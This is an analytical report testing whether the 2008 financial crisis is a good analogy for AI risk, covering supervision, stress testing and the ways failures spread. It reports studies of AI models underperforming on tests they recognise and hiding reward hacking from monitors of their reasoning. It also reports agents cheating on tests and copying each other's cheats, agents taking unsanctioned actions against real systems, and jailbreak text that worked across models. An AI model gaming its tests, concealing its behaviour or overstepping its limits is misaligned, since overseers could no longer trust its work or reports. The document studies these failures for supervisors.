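# Where the 2008 financial crisis analogy for AI risk breaks down

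## What the comparison with 2008 claims

The financial crisis of 2007–09, usually called the 2008 crisis, began in the American mortgage market and led to a worldwide recession. Governments rewrote much of banking regulation in response. Some writers on artificial intelligence warn that AI companies are now in the position banks were in shortly before the crash, and some recommend that governments copy the institutions they created after it. That advice depends on the two dangers working in similar ways, so the comparison has to start with what happened to the banks.

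### How the crisis ran

Before 2007, American lenders made a growing number of mortgages, including subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with weak credit records. Banks bundled the loans into securities and sold them around the world. They also kept many and paid for them with borrowed money.

A bank with assets of 100 might have borrowed 96. The other 4 is capital, the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first. If the assets lose 2% of their value, they are worth 98 and the bank still owes 96, so half its capital is gone. A 4% loss would wipe out all of it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, found that by 2007 the five major investment banks had as little as $1 of capital for every $40 of assets on one measure (cited in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*). At that level, a fall of less than 3% in asset values could wipe out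 a firm.

From 2007, house prices fell, more borrowers lost their homes, and nobody could tell which firms held the bad loans. The sums were smaller than the damage that followed might suggest. *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (Bernanke, 2012) put the stock of subprime mortgages at well under $1 trillion and the possible losses at hundreds of billions. Bernanke, who chaired the US central bank during the crisis, remarked that world stock markets sometimes lose more than that in a day without obvious harm.

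The losses turned into a panic because much of the borrowing behind them was very short-term, and some of it came due every morning. In the repo market, a lender takes securities as collateral and lends slightly less than they are worth; the gap is the "haircut". Suppose the bank above borrows its 96 this way, at a haircut of 4%. If worried lenders raise the haircut to 10%, its capital of 4 can support assets of only 40, and it must sell the other 60 even though it has not yet lost anything. During the crisis, some lenders stopped lending altogether, much as depositors withdraw their money in a bank run.

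Forced sales led to more forced sales. If the rush to sell pushes prices down by 7%, our bank loses 4.2 on its sale of 60, which is more than its capital. Every other firm with similar securities must also mark them down, which makes its lenders nervous, and they ask for larger haircuts. Bernanke saw this spiral at full force around the near-failure of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, and again that September, when Lehman Brothers failed. Stopping it took emergency lending by central banks and large public rescues. This spread of failure between firms, through debts, withdrawn funding and falling prices of assets they all hold, is called balance-sheet contagion.

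Systemic risk is one of two terms from the aftermath of the 2008 crisis that recur in the AI debate. Following Kaufman and Scott, it can be defined as the risk that a whole system breaks down, as opposed to one of its parts. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sets their definition beside a narrower one by Schwarcz, who defines it as the probability that one event starts a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets. An AI disaster could meet the broad definition without any chain of losses. The EU's AI Act makes the term less clear still by tying systemic risk to the capabilities of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Hacker and colleagues object that finance researchers locate the danger in how parts interact, whereas the Act ties it to a single model.

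Macroprudential policy aims at the stability of the whole financial system, not the soundness of each firm. Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked firms one at a time. Bernanke noted that in the United States and most other rich countries, no public body had both the mandate and the power to limit risks that arose from what firms did collectively.

### Three claims that share a name

People who compare AI to the 2008 crisis may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

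One claim is that a collapse in AI investment could cause a financial crisis. *Progress and peril* (2026), from the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, is a prominent example. The five largest operators of cloud data centres are set to spend over a trillion dollars on AI across 2025 and 2026. Their earnings and free cash flow can't keep up with this spending, and some have begun to borrow. Chip makers and cloud companies also buy stakes in AI developers, which then commit to buy chips or computing power, an arrangement known as circular financing. If returns disappoint, share prices could fall, lenders could reassess corporate debt, and credit to companies could freeze.

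The BIS wrote that such a repricing "has the potential to be similarly disruptive" to the 2008 crisis and the "dash for cash" of March 2020, when investors sold almost anything to raise money as the pandemic began. The 2020 episode did not become a banking crisis. Press coverage tended to mention only 2008, the more frightening precedent. In *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*, for example, Constantin (2026) reported a warning of disruption comparable to 2008. In *Financing the AI boom*, the BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", provided that AI firms meet high expectations of their earnings.

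Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes the European Central Bank's November 2026 review, which said a "shift in the AI narrative" could make prices fall abruptly. Yet ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also suggests that euro area banks may have no material direct exposure to a correction in AI-related assets. Losses would more likely reach them through funds and other non-banks, and they hold far more capital than banks did in 2008. This evidence points to a real danger that only partly resembles that crisis.

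A different claim is that AI inside financial firms could make a crisis worse, whatever started it. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model investors who each choose to stay in a position or run. A crisis comes when the share who run exceeds the system's resilience. Staying costs *c* and pays *b* if no crisis comes. Human traders are slow, so their attempt to get out succeeds only with probability *p*; AI systems always get out in time. If AI systems make up a share *μ* of investors, the system fails whenever its resilience lies below

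(*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*].

If, for illustration, *c*/*b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 with no AI. When AI systems make up half the investors, it rises to 0.4, so a financial system with a resilience of 0.35, which would have survived before, now fails. Common data and similar models also make failure more likely, because they lead many firms to act at once. But better information means fewer pointless runs on a sound system. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports the ECB's finding that firms using AI for different tasks can still share a risk through a common provider.

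Both of these claims are about failures of the financial system, so the lessons of 2008 apply more or less directly. This report tests the remaining claim, that failures of AI systems themselves resemble 2008. For example, a flaw in one frontier model could appear in every product built on it, or a swarm of AI agents (systems that take actions towards a goal with little supervision) could do damage faster than anyone can stop them. Such failures could shut down a power grid or cause an epidemic without involving any bank. Neither circular financing nor a healthy stock market is therefore evidence for or against this claim.

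### Who likens AI failures to 2008

Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) made an early version of the comparison in *The AI power paradox*. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman ran the AI company Inflection at the time. They proposed "technoprudentialism", modelled on macroprudential policy. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) defined it as identifying and limiting technology's systemic risks to global stability before they materialise, without stifling innovation. After the crisis, governments set up the Financial Stability Board, where central banks, finance ministries and regulators look for weak points in the world's financial system and coordinate a response. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a counterpart for AI, a "Geotechnology Stability Board", which would deal with large technology companies much as financial authorities deal with systemically important banks.

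This use of the analogy is narrower than it first appears. The same essay models two other bodies on climate science and arms control, and it criticises people who squeeze AI into existing frameworks. It argues for prevention over later repair partly because some harms from AI may be irreversible. It says the board would reduce "the risk of contagion", but the only spread it describes at length is the leaking and copying of models, and nothing like that caused the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

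Paech and Cohen, in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 working paper for the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies, make the fullest case. LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026) counts eighteen case studies behind it, from the 2008 crisis and the later rise of digital finance. The paper covers the digital economy at large, with AI as one part, and finds six challenges that regulators in both fields share:

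- Firms know much more than their supervisors.
- Supervisors struggle to recognise systemic risk.
- Rules adapt too slowly.
- The timing of intervention matters, because early choices become hard to undo.
- Regulation has to be effective in practice.
- Countries have to coordinate.

Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* compares today's supervisors of digital technology with financial regulators before 2008. Those regulators could see almost none of the about $60 trillion in "shadow banking", bank-like business outside bank regulation. Today's supervisors face algorithms whose makers disclose how they work partially, late or not at all. Paech thinks the digital case is harder in one respect, because financial supervisors could at least agree that they wanted stability, whereas governments disagree about privacy, competition and free expression,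 and no technical standard will settle those disagreements. Paech concludes that governing digital technology will take money and staff on the scale of the post-crisis reforms.

Most of the six challenges describe the regulator's position, with little about how harm spreads. Almost any fast-moving industry presents these challenges, so they are hard to refute but not enough to support the whole comparison. A drug regulator also knows less than the drug company, but that doesn't imply that medicines are about to cause a crisis like 2008. On the spread of harm, Paech's evidence is that financial authorities have named AI as a possible new channel of systemic risk within finance. This supports the claim about AI inside financial firms but leaves open whether harm from an AI failure outside finance would spread in the same way.

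The bluntest version of the comparison is *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, a May 2026 post by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). It opens with Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, who told central bankers in 2005 that new financial instruments had not made the world safer. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, called his premise "slightly Luddite". The post then lists four faults that people had identified before the crash but not fixed: banks calculated their capital requirements with their own models, supervision was voluntary, firms paid the agencies that rated their products, and lobbying decided which activities the rules covered. It claims that "the same is happening with AI" twenty years later.

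The post is a recruitment notice and does not match each fault to a fact about AI companies, but its programme shows what CeSIA has in mind: binding risk thresholds, tests that do not depend on a company's goodwill, disclosure required by law, and international coordination. The history is less settled than the post suggests. CeSIA says that supervisors in the voluntary programme could inspect the books but could not compel changes. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission rejected the general excuse that regulators lacked power, and concluded that the Securities and Exchange Commission could have required the big investment banks to hold more capital. If the inquiry was right, binding rules for AI would be a start, but officials would still have to be willing to use them.

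### How to test the analogy

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials to use history, recommended in *Thinking in Time* (1986) listing the likenesses and differences before using an analogy. Such a list is useful, but it does not show which entries matter. Three members of the US inquiry, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, made a similar complaint in their dissent from their colleagues' report: "Not everything that went wrong during the financial crisis caused the crisis." An AI company may share with the banks of 2006 a fault that had little to do with their collapse.

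Bernanke's comparison of the dot-com and housing crashes shows why an analogy should match causes as well as surface features. The fall in dot-com shares a few years before the crisis destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth, and the fall in house prices destroyed nearly $7 trillion. Yet the dot-com crash brought a short, mild recession and no major financial instability. The outcomes differed because of debt and the concentration of losses. The dot-com losses were spread across many kinds of investor, while the housing losses fell on a few heavily indebted firms at the centre of the financial system, which then had to sell assets. Anyone who expected the same outcome both times because a huge asset bubble was bursting would have been wrong once.

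The same procedure works for AI. It involves stating the lesson to be borrowed, naming the mechanism that made it true in finance, and checking whether AI has that mechanism. One such lesson is that firms should hold more capital. This works for a bank because the first harm is a loss on the bank's own books, which a larger cushion can absorb before it reaches anyone else. If an AI system shuts down a hospital network, the developer's capital may pay for compensation afterwards, but it does not keep the network running. The lesson therefore does not transfer in its original form. Someone might still defend it on other grounds, for example that a company with more of its own money at stake takes more care, but that would be a new argument needing its own evidence.

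Finally, it matters whether a difference between AI and banking is a reason to worry more or less. Critics of an analogy often treat any difference as a reason to worry less. The difference in the hospital example is a reason to worry more, because a protection that banks have is missing. Other differences remove a danger. For example, a company that owes nothing overnight cannot fail because its lenders refuse to renew their loans in the morning.

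## Could supervisors see an AI crisis building?

Large banks today report their capital, outside auditors check their accounts, and supervisors can demand confidential data on loans and trades. Supervisors also run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a scenario such as a deep recession. Overseers of AI, by contrast, have few agreed measures of danger and, as Paech of the LSE argues, no common aim. If this difference is real, an AI crisis would be harder to see coming than a banking crisis, and the comparison with 2008 understates AI risk.

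### What AI overseers can demand

The European Union has the firmest rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay the toughest rules on high-risk systems, some of them until 2028, but those rules are in a separate part of the Act that covers uses such as recruitment. Models that never reach the market are a more serious gap. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that tools a company builds purely for its own use fall largely outside the Act, although companies often use their most capable models internally first.

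According to Mehta, neither of the US federal agencies best placed to collect reports of AI incidents has the power to require them. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law attaches duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to "critical safety incidents". The paper cites a comparison with the EU Act that found no duty to report near misses.

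The UK set up its AI Security Institute without statutory powers, and the institute has tested models by agreement with their developers. In July 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people on nineteen occasions across ten evaluation runs. Testing can therefore expose a danger before an accident does, but the testers often have no authority to respond. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, excluding the US and China, and found that only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models and that almost no evaluation body can act on its findings. By contrast, a bank that does badly in a stress test faces limits on what it may pay its shareholders.

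### A capital ratio for AI

Mehta has tried to give AI supervisors something like a capital ratio. Under the proposal, companies would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearing house. They would also owe "safety buffers" that grow with the risk, in the form of testing, audits and restrictions on use. The idea comes from the way bank rules weight assets: a supervisor multiplies each asset by a risk weight, so that a risky loan calls for more capital than a government bond. Mehta's counterpart is called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

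ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

Here *C* is the amount of computation used to train the model, *A* is its autonomy, and *R* is its reach, meaning how many other systems and users it could affect if it went wrong. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

Mehta's example is a research agent that about 400 people use inside a lab. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It scores 0.70 for autonomy because it has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot deploy code by itself. It scores 0.15 for reach because few people use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. Multiplying the three numbers gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. Both scores are estimates, and Mehta allows a range of 0.55 to 0.85 for autonomy and 0.10 to 0.25 for reach. The illustrative threshold for the strictest tier of safeguards is 5 ×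 10²⁵.

| Autonomy (*A*) | Reach (*R*) | ECAR (× 10²⁵) | Strictest tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.65 | No |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 3.15 | No |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 3.83 | No |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 5.25 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 6.38 | Yes |

The highest figure for the agent is nearly four times the lowest, and the choice of figure affects which restrictions apply. In the strictest tier, the agent needs at least 1,000 weighted hours of expert attempts to make it misbehave and a score of at least 0.75 for behaving safely under pressure. It has 588 hours and a score of 0.62, so the lab would have to cut it off from the software pipeline until an independent audit and could not give it more users or tools. On the central estimate of 3.15, neither minimum would apply.

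Mehta resolves the uncertainty about the agent's autonomy and reach by taking the cautious end of both ranges, which puts the agent in the strictest tier. The lab has disclosed only part of what the agent's tools can do, and Mehta says this is what puts the agent in that tier, so the lab is penalized for secrecy. The scores in the table don't support that explanation. Uncertainty about the tools widens the autonomy range, but even the highest autonomy score leaves the agent below the strictest tier unless its reach score also rises, whereas uncertainty about reach is enough by itself to put the agent there.

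The relative scale causes another problem. If a rival builds a far more autonomous system, that system becomes the new 1, and the agent's own score might drop from 0.70 to 0.35. The agent's ECAR would then halve, although the agent itself hadn't changed. If all labs' systems became more autonomous together, their scores would stay the same. Mehta regards this re-anchoring as suited to macroprudential policy and adds a separate index of how fast the whole frontier is moving, based partly on tests for dangerous capabilities. Supervisors would have to rely heavily on that index to detect a build-up shared by all labs.

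Three of the limits Mehta concedes concern what a supervisor could see. An auditor can check that a bank's assets equal its debts plus its capital, but AI capability has no equivalent identity. Banks' lenders and trading partners also reprice their risk continuously, whereas no market prices the chance that a lab's model will do harm. AI capabilities move in cycles of weeks to quarters, while credit cycles last for years, so supervisors would have less time for judgement. Mehta acknowledges that ratios and tiers might therefore give false assurance, and wants pilot exercises to test the numbers before anyone relies on them.

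### How much bank supervisors saw before 2008

The comparison so far has been with banking after the post-crisis reforms. Supervisors' earlier record is poor. The best-documented failure involves Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-chartered companies that together held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. Their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), spent almost a decade on a stress test and tied their capital requirements to it from 2002. Prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". Both companies held more than the required capital in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government took control of both, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

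In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered ordinary 30-year mortgages. Its bad scenario had house prices falling 11%, but they actually fell 18%. Worse, the scenario had prices rising slightly for the first ten quarters, which is when new mortgages become increasingly likely to default. The economists do not condemn the test merely because its scenario was too mild, since a test severe enough to rule out any failure could cost more than it saved.

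OFHEO based its default forecasts on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated the forecasts. Defaults in the crisis ran at four to five times the predicted rate. The test also left out any loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would make later, yet more than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. Similarly, a safety test done before an AI model's release doesn't cover new tools or customers if the developer connects the model to them later.

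Private rating agencies also failed to expect such a large fall in house prices. Banks paid these agencies, which sometimes helped to design the mortgage securities they would grade. AI companies that choose and pay their own evaluators create the same conflict of interest.

Compliance with the rules was also a poor predictor of which banks would survive. Foglia, in a 2017 commentary for Project Syndicate, cites a study by Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, of 101 banks with balance sheets above $100 billion. The vast majority of those that failed, including Lehman Brothers, had broken no prudential rules. Eleven of the banks already met the capital requirements of Basel III, the tougher international standard that followed the crisis, but four of them still failed.

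The advantages that Mehta says AI lacks have not always helped bank supervisors. Frame and colleagues note that OFHEO made Fannie Mae correct its accounts in 2005, and the new figures showed that its capital had been below the legal minimum in 2002 and 2003. Market prices also understated the risk, because investors expected the government to stand behind Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and so lent to them at low interest rates.

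So the gap between AI and finance is narrower than a comparison with today's supervisors suggests, but part of it remains. Frame and colleagues reran the test with regular updates and a few more facts about borrowers and local conditions, and it showed a shortage of capital about a year before the collapse. Adding the actual path of house prices, which nobody knew at the time, moved the warning to almost two years before. OFHEO could have made the updates because lenders had records of millions of loans and everyone agreed on what a default was. AI has no comparable record of large failures, and more diligence by supervisors can't create one, so nobody can check whether an ECAR of 5 × 10²⁵ is where danger starts. And a year's warning, which might have been enough to raise capital, would span several of Mehta's AI cycles.

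### How firms and models defeat the measures

From the mid-1990s, regulators let large banks calculate their own capital needs with their own models. *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* (Haldane, 2013) compared this to schoolteachers marking their own pupils' exams. Across 17 major international banks, the average risk weight fell from over 70% in 1993 to below 40% at the end of 2011. In the years before the crisis, banks' assets were growing relative to their capital, which indicated that banking was becoming riskier, while the falling risk weights suggested it was becoming much safer. When regulators asked British banks to assess identical portfolios, their risk weights differed by a factor of three to five, much like the spread of guesses about Mehta's agent.

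The Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, responded with a floor. A bank's own model may not reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives 60 and the bank's model gives 30, the bank must hold capital against 43.5. Mehta wants a similar floor for ECAR, with published tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and the lab's own score printed beside the standard one. That would make it harder for a lab to pick favourable numbers, but the floor would still depend on a standard score that could be wrong.

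AI also allows a kind of gaming that has no close parallel in mortgages. A frontier model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a borrower does not become more likely to repay because a supervisor is looking at the loan. Mehta cites experiments in which models performed below their ability on evaluations they could recognise. Training can also remove the signs that a supervisor would look for. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which a small training run, separate from any released model, put pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task.

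Google was looking for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to a good score without doing the task properly. During the run, language about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the finished solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure was probably the cause.

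Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving, just as risk weights made banks look safer before 2008. This was one small run, and a lab can avoid this effect by not penalising what the model writes in its reasoning. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, also reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The value of such a finding to a supervisor depends on how the testers detect cheating, because a count of openly discussed shortcuts cannot distinguish less cheating from better-hidden cheating. Checks on the finished work can show a real improvement.

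### Fewer firms to watch

AI supervisors have far fewer firms to watch than financial supervisors do, which is a clear advantage. The US had about 8,500 insured banks before the crisis but has only a handful of companies at the AI frontier. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigned a team of 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest banking groups. A government could do the same for every frontier lab at modest cost, and the teams could follow work between releases without waiting for reports. In this respect, the 2008 comparison may make AI risk look harder to see than it needs to be.

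Having few firms to supervise was not enough for OFHEO, though, which had only two companies to watch, with about 75% of their business in one type of mortgage. A team inside each AI lab also wouldn't see everything that customers build with the lab's models. Close supervision of a few firms helps if the supervisors keep their tests up to date and have the power to act on the results.

### What carries over to testing and disclosure

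OFHEO's experience suggests that supervisors should publish results but keep parts of the test secret. The law required OFHEO to disclose its whole model, which made changes cumbersome and may explain why it never updated the forecasts. After the crisis, the Federal Reserve withheld the workings of its models so that banks could not arrange their books to pass. AI evaluators have an even stronger reason to withhold their questions and replace them often, because a lab could train a model on any they published.

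The lesson of the rating agencies, that evaluators need independence from the company they assess, also holds for AI. Evaluators also need enough access to find problems. Mehta's example illustrates both requirements with placeholder weights. The lab's own team spends 1,200 hours attacking the agent, which count as 360 because the team is not independent. A government institute's 80 hours count as 32 because it can reach the model only through an outside interface.

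Disclosure rules are easier to carry over from finance to AI than methods of measuring risk. Paech advises using reporting duties to give supervisors visibility before a crisis, which governments did for derivatives only after 2008. Supervisors can require reports of near misses, or a list of the tools and systems that an internal model can reach, without an agreed formula for risk. Those reports would fill two of the largest gaps in current law and, over time, supply some of the historical record that AI supervision lacks.

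Supervisors should also keep a simple check that nobody has an incentive to distort. Haldane reviewed studies of bank failures and found that a plain ratio of capital to assets usually predicted them at least as well as complex risk-weighted ratios, though neither was a strong predictor. Google's staff could tell that hacking had increased because they examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. Supervisors can't yet set a pass mark for AI models as they do for banks. A threshold for ECAR could help them decide which lab to inspect first, but there is no evidence that a model below it is safe.

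## Would an AI failure spread the way bank failures did?

In 2008, failure spread between banks through unpaid debts, withdrawn funding and forced sales (balance-sheet contagion). AI developers rarely depend on one another in these ways, so in this respect the comparison with 2008 overstates AI risk. But AI failures can also spread in ways that don't involve debt.

### How losses travel between banks

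Economists have long disagreed about whether links between banks protect or endanger them. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi showed that links can do either, depending on the size of the loss. In their model, banks owe one another money but must pay depositors and other outside creditors first. A bank that cannot then repay other banks in full divides what it has left among them, and the shortfall may cause them to fail.

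In a simple example, four banks have each borrowed 10 from the others and lent 10 to them. In a normal year, each has 1 to spare after paying its debts. One bank then loses 3.5. Its spare money covers 1, and it fails with 2.5 unpaid. If it borrowed equally from the other three, each of them loses about 0.8 and survives. If the banks instead lend in a ring, so that each has only one creditor, the first bank's creditor loses the whole 2.5 and fails with 1.5 unpaid. The next bank loses that 1.5 and fails with 0.5 unpaid, which the last bank can absorb.

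With a loss of 6, dense links no longer help. The first bank is now 5 short, so each of the other three loses almost 1.7. That is more than any of them can spare, and all four fail. If the banks had formed two separate pairs, lending only within the pair, only the first bank and its partner would have failed.

| Who lends to whom | Banks that fail after a loss of 3.5 | Banks that fail after a loss of 6 |
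|---|---|---|
| Each bank to one other, in a ring | 3 | 4 |
| Every bank to every other | 1 | 4 |
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 2 |

The turning point is the number of banks multiplied by the amount each can spare, here 4. If the loss is larger, the banks together cannot cover it, and depositors and other outside creditors must bear some of it. Lending only in separate pairs saves two banks by shifting more of the loss to those creditors, who bear 4 of the 6 lost, compared with 2 when every bank lends to every other.

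The turning point falls if several banks suffer the loss at once. It is 2 per bank if two are hit and 1 per bank if all four are. Each bank could have covered a loss of 1 alone, so the links give no protection when all four are hit. A fault in an AI product that everyone uses is closer to that case than to the failure of a single bank.

### One product, many users

Hacker and colleagues sort the systemic risks of AI into four levels:

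- **Single model:** many organisations rely on one model, so a bias in it turns up in hiring, lending and content moderation alike.
- **Several models:** models fail together because their developers used similar data or designs. Coordinated failures among AI agents also belong here.
- **Model and platform:** a large platform amplifies the harm. The paper's example is Grok, the chatbot that produced sexual images of people without their consent at scale on the social network X.
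- **Model and institution:** an institution builds a model into its decisions, as when police forces use predictions from biased records to decide where to send officers.

The victims need not owe one another anything at any of these levels. The platform and institution levels mostly concern how much harm a failure does once it reaches an organisation. Whether it reaches many organisations depends more on what they share.

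The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a precedent for the failure of a single widely used AI model, although it involved ordinary security software. CrowdStrike sent out an update that made the software look for a 21st input when only 20 existed, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines went down, less than 1% of the total, but they belonged to so many large organisations that airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Mac and Linux computers kept working.

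CrowdStrike's faulty update reached each airline directly, so the fault did not spread from one airline to another, and rich airlines were as exposed as poor ones. Many banks also shared an exposure in 2008 because they held the same mortgage securities, but those losses emerged over months, while the update did its damage in minutes. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers could likewise change the model for all its customers at once. It could also try each change on a few customers first, as CrowdStrike began doing for such updates after the outage.

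### Do different models fail together?

A company that fears such a failure might buy models from several developers, but this helps less if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers, so a company that buys the two best models gets less variety than it might expect from two developers.

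Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the lost variety. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. If *k* models make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

independent models. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On this formula, no number of further models with the same correlation could raise the total above 2.6.

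The models may fail together only because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the apparent excess of shared errors and sometimes reversed it. However, they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot common to all the models would look like a hard question. They demonstrated this problem with OpenAI's models, which seemed to have little in common when analysed alone, but the correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies.

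Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, which avoids that circularity. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall against independent voters on the main dataset, or 13.5% on a finer scale. This doesn't settle why the models err together, because a question that people find easy may still be hard for every language model. The reason hardly matters to a hospital that relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, since the second can't catch a mistake that both make.

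Choosing models that differ from one another helps reduce shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. They estimated how different each pair of models was by using a compression program to look for shared structure in their writing. The most different pairs shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs.

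Wrong answers to test questions are only indirect evidence about attacks, because attackers deliberately look for weaknesses. An attack that works on one company's model can also work on another's, but not always. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that text designed to break the safeguards of open models also worked on several commercial models, though rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2.

### Agents that copy one another

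Of the ways an AI failure could spread, copying between agents looks most like financial contagion, because one failure causes the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this copying with programming problems that each had one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code to fool the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. Even so, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

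Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16. Each team shared a file of the code its members had submitted in the previous round, and an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Catching the cheating only partly stopped it from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated themselves.

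The largest experiment used twelve networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether that code had been accepted, and Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The team experiments are better evidence of cause, because in the networks only the agents next to the planted cheat were given a cheating neighbour at random.

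These results come from one kind of programming task, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. The cheating also stopped when the networks moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But when agents stayed in one conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not.

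Copying differs from debt in two ways that affect the remedy. In the four-bank example, the loss of 6 doesn't grow as it passes from bank to bank, and each bank's spare money absorbs part of it. A cheat doesn't shrink when an agent copies it, and the next agent then has two examples to follow. Banks also record their debts in their accounts, so a supervisor can work out beforehand who would suffer from a default. There is no equivalent record of which agents have read one another's work, although a company could keep a log.

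Most importantly, capital has no effect on copying. If each of the four banks had 2 to spare, the turning point would rise to 8, and with every bank lending to every other, a loss of 6 would bring down only the first. An AI company with twice the capital would have agents that copy just as much. Warnings did help in Vaid's networks. When honest agents posted messages about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without the messages. Warnings worked much less well once a cheat had been accepted. In one team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. For failures that spread by copying, the comparison with 2008 understates the risk from AI because it wrongly suggests that more capital would protect against them.

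### Is it new that the product acts?

AI agents pursue goals, but so did the bankers who made and traded mortgage securities. Anyone who argues that AI is a new kind of danger because agents have goals and securities don't is comparing agents with the wrong part of the financial system. Danielsson, whose model of AI investors appeared earlier, has argued since the early 2000s that the most dangerous financial risk comes from market participants reacting to one another. A trader sells because others are selling, and the sale gives the others another reason to sell.

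Bankers also copied one another. Before the crisis, many lenders relaxed their standards because competitors with looser standards were taking their business. In July 2007 Chuck Prince, then head of Citigroup, explained why the bank was still financing risky buyouts: "As long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." Aims and imitation alone therefore don't distinguish AI from finance.

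The remaining difference is that an AI product itself acts, and runs in many identical copies. A flaw in an AI model can change the behaviour of every agent built on it, whereas a bad mortgage security could lose its owner money but could not change how the owner's staff behaved. A bank's traders also differ in experience and temperament, so some will refuse to join in, as Claude did in Vaid's tests. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model has no such variety unless it adds other models.

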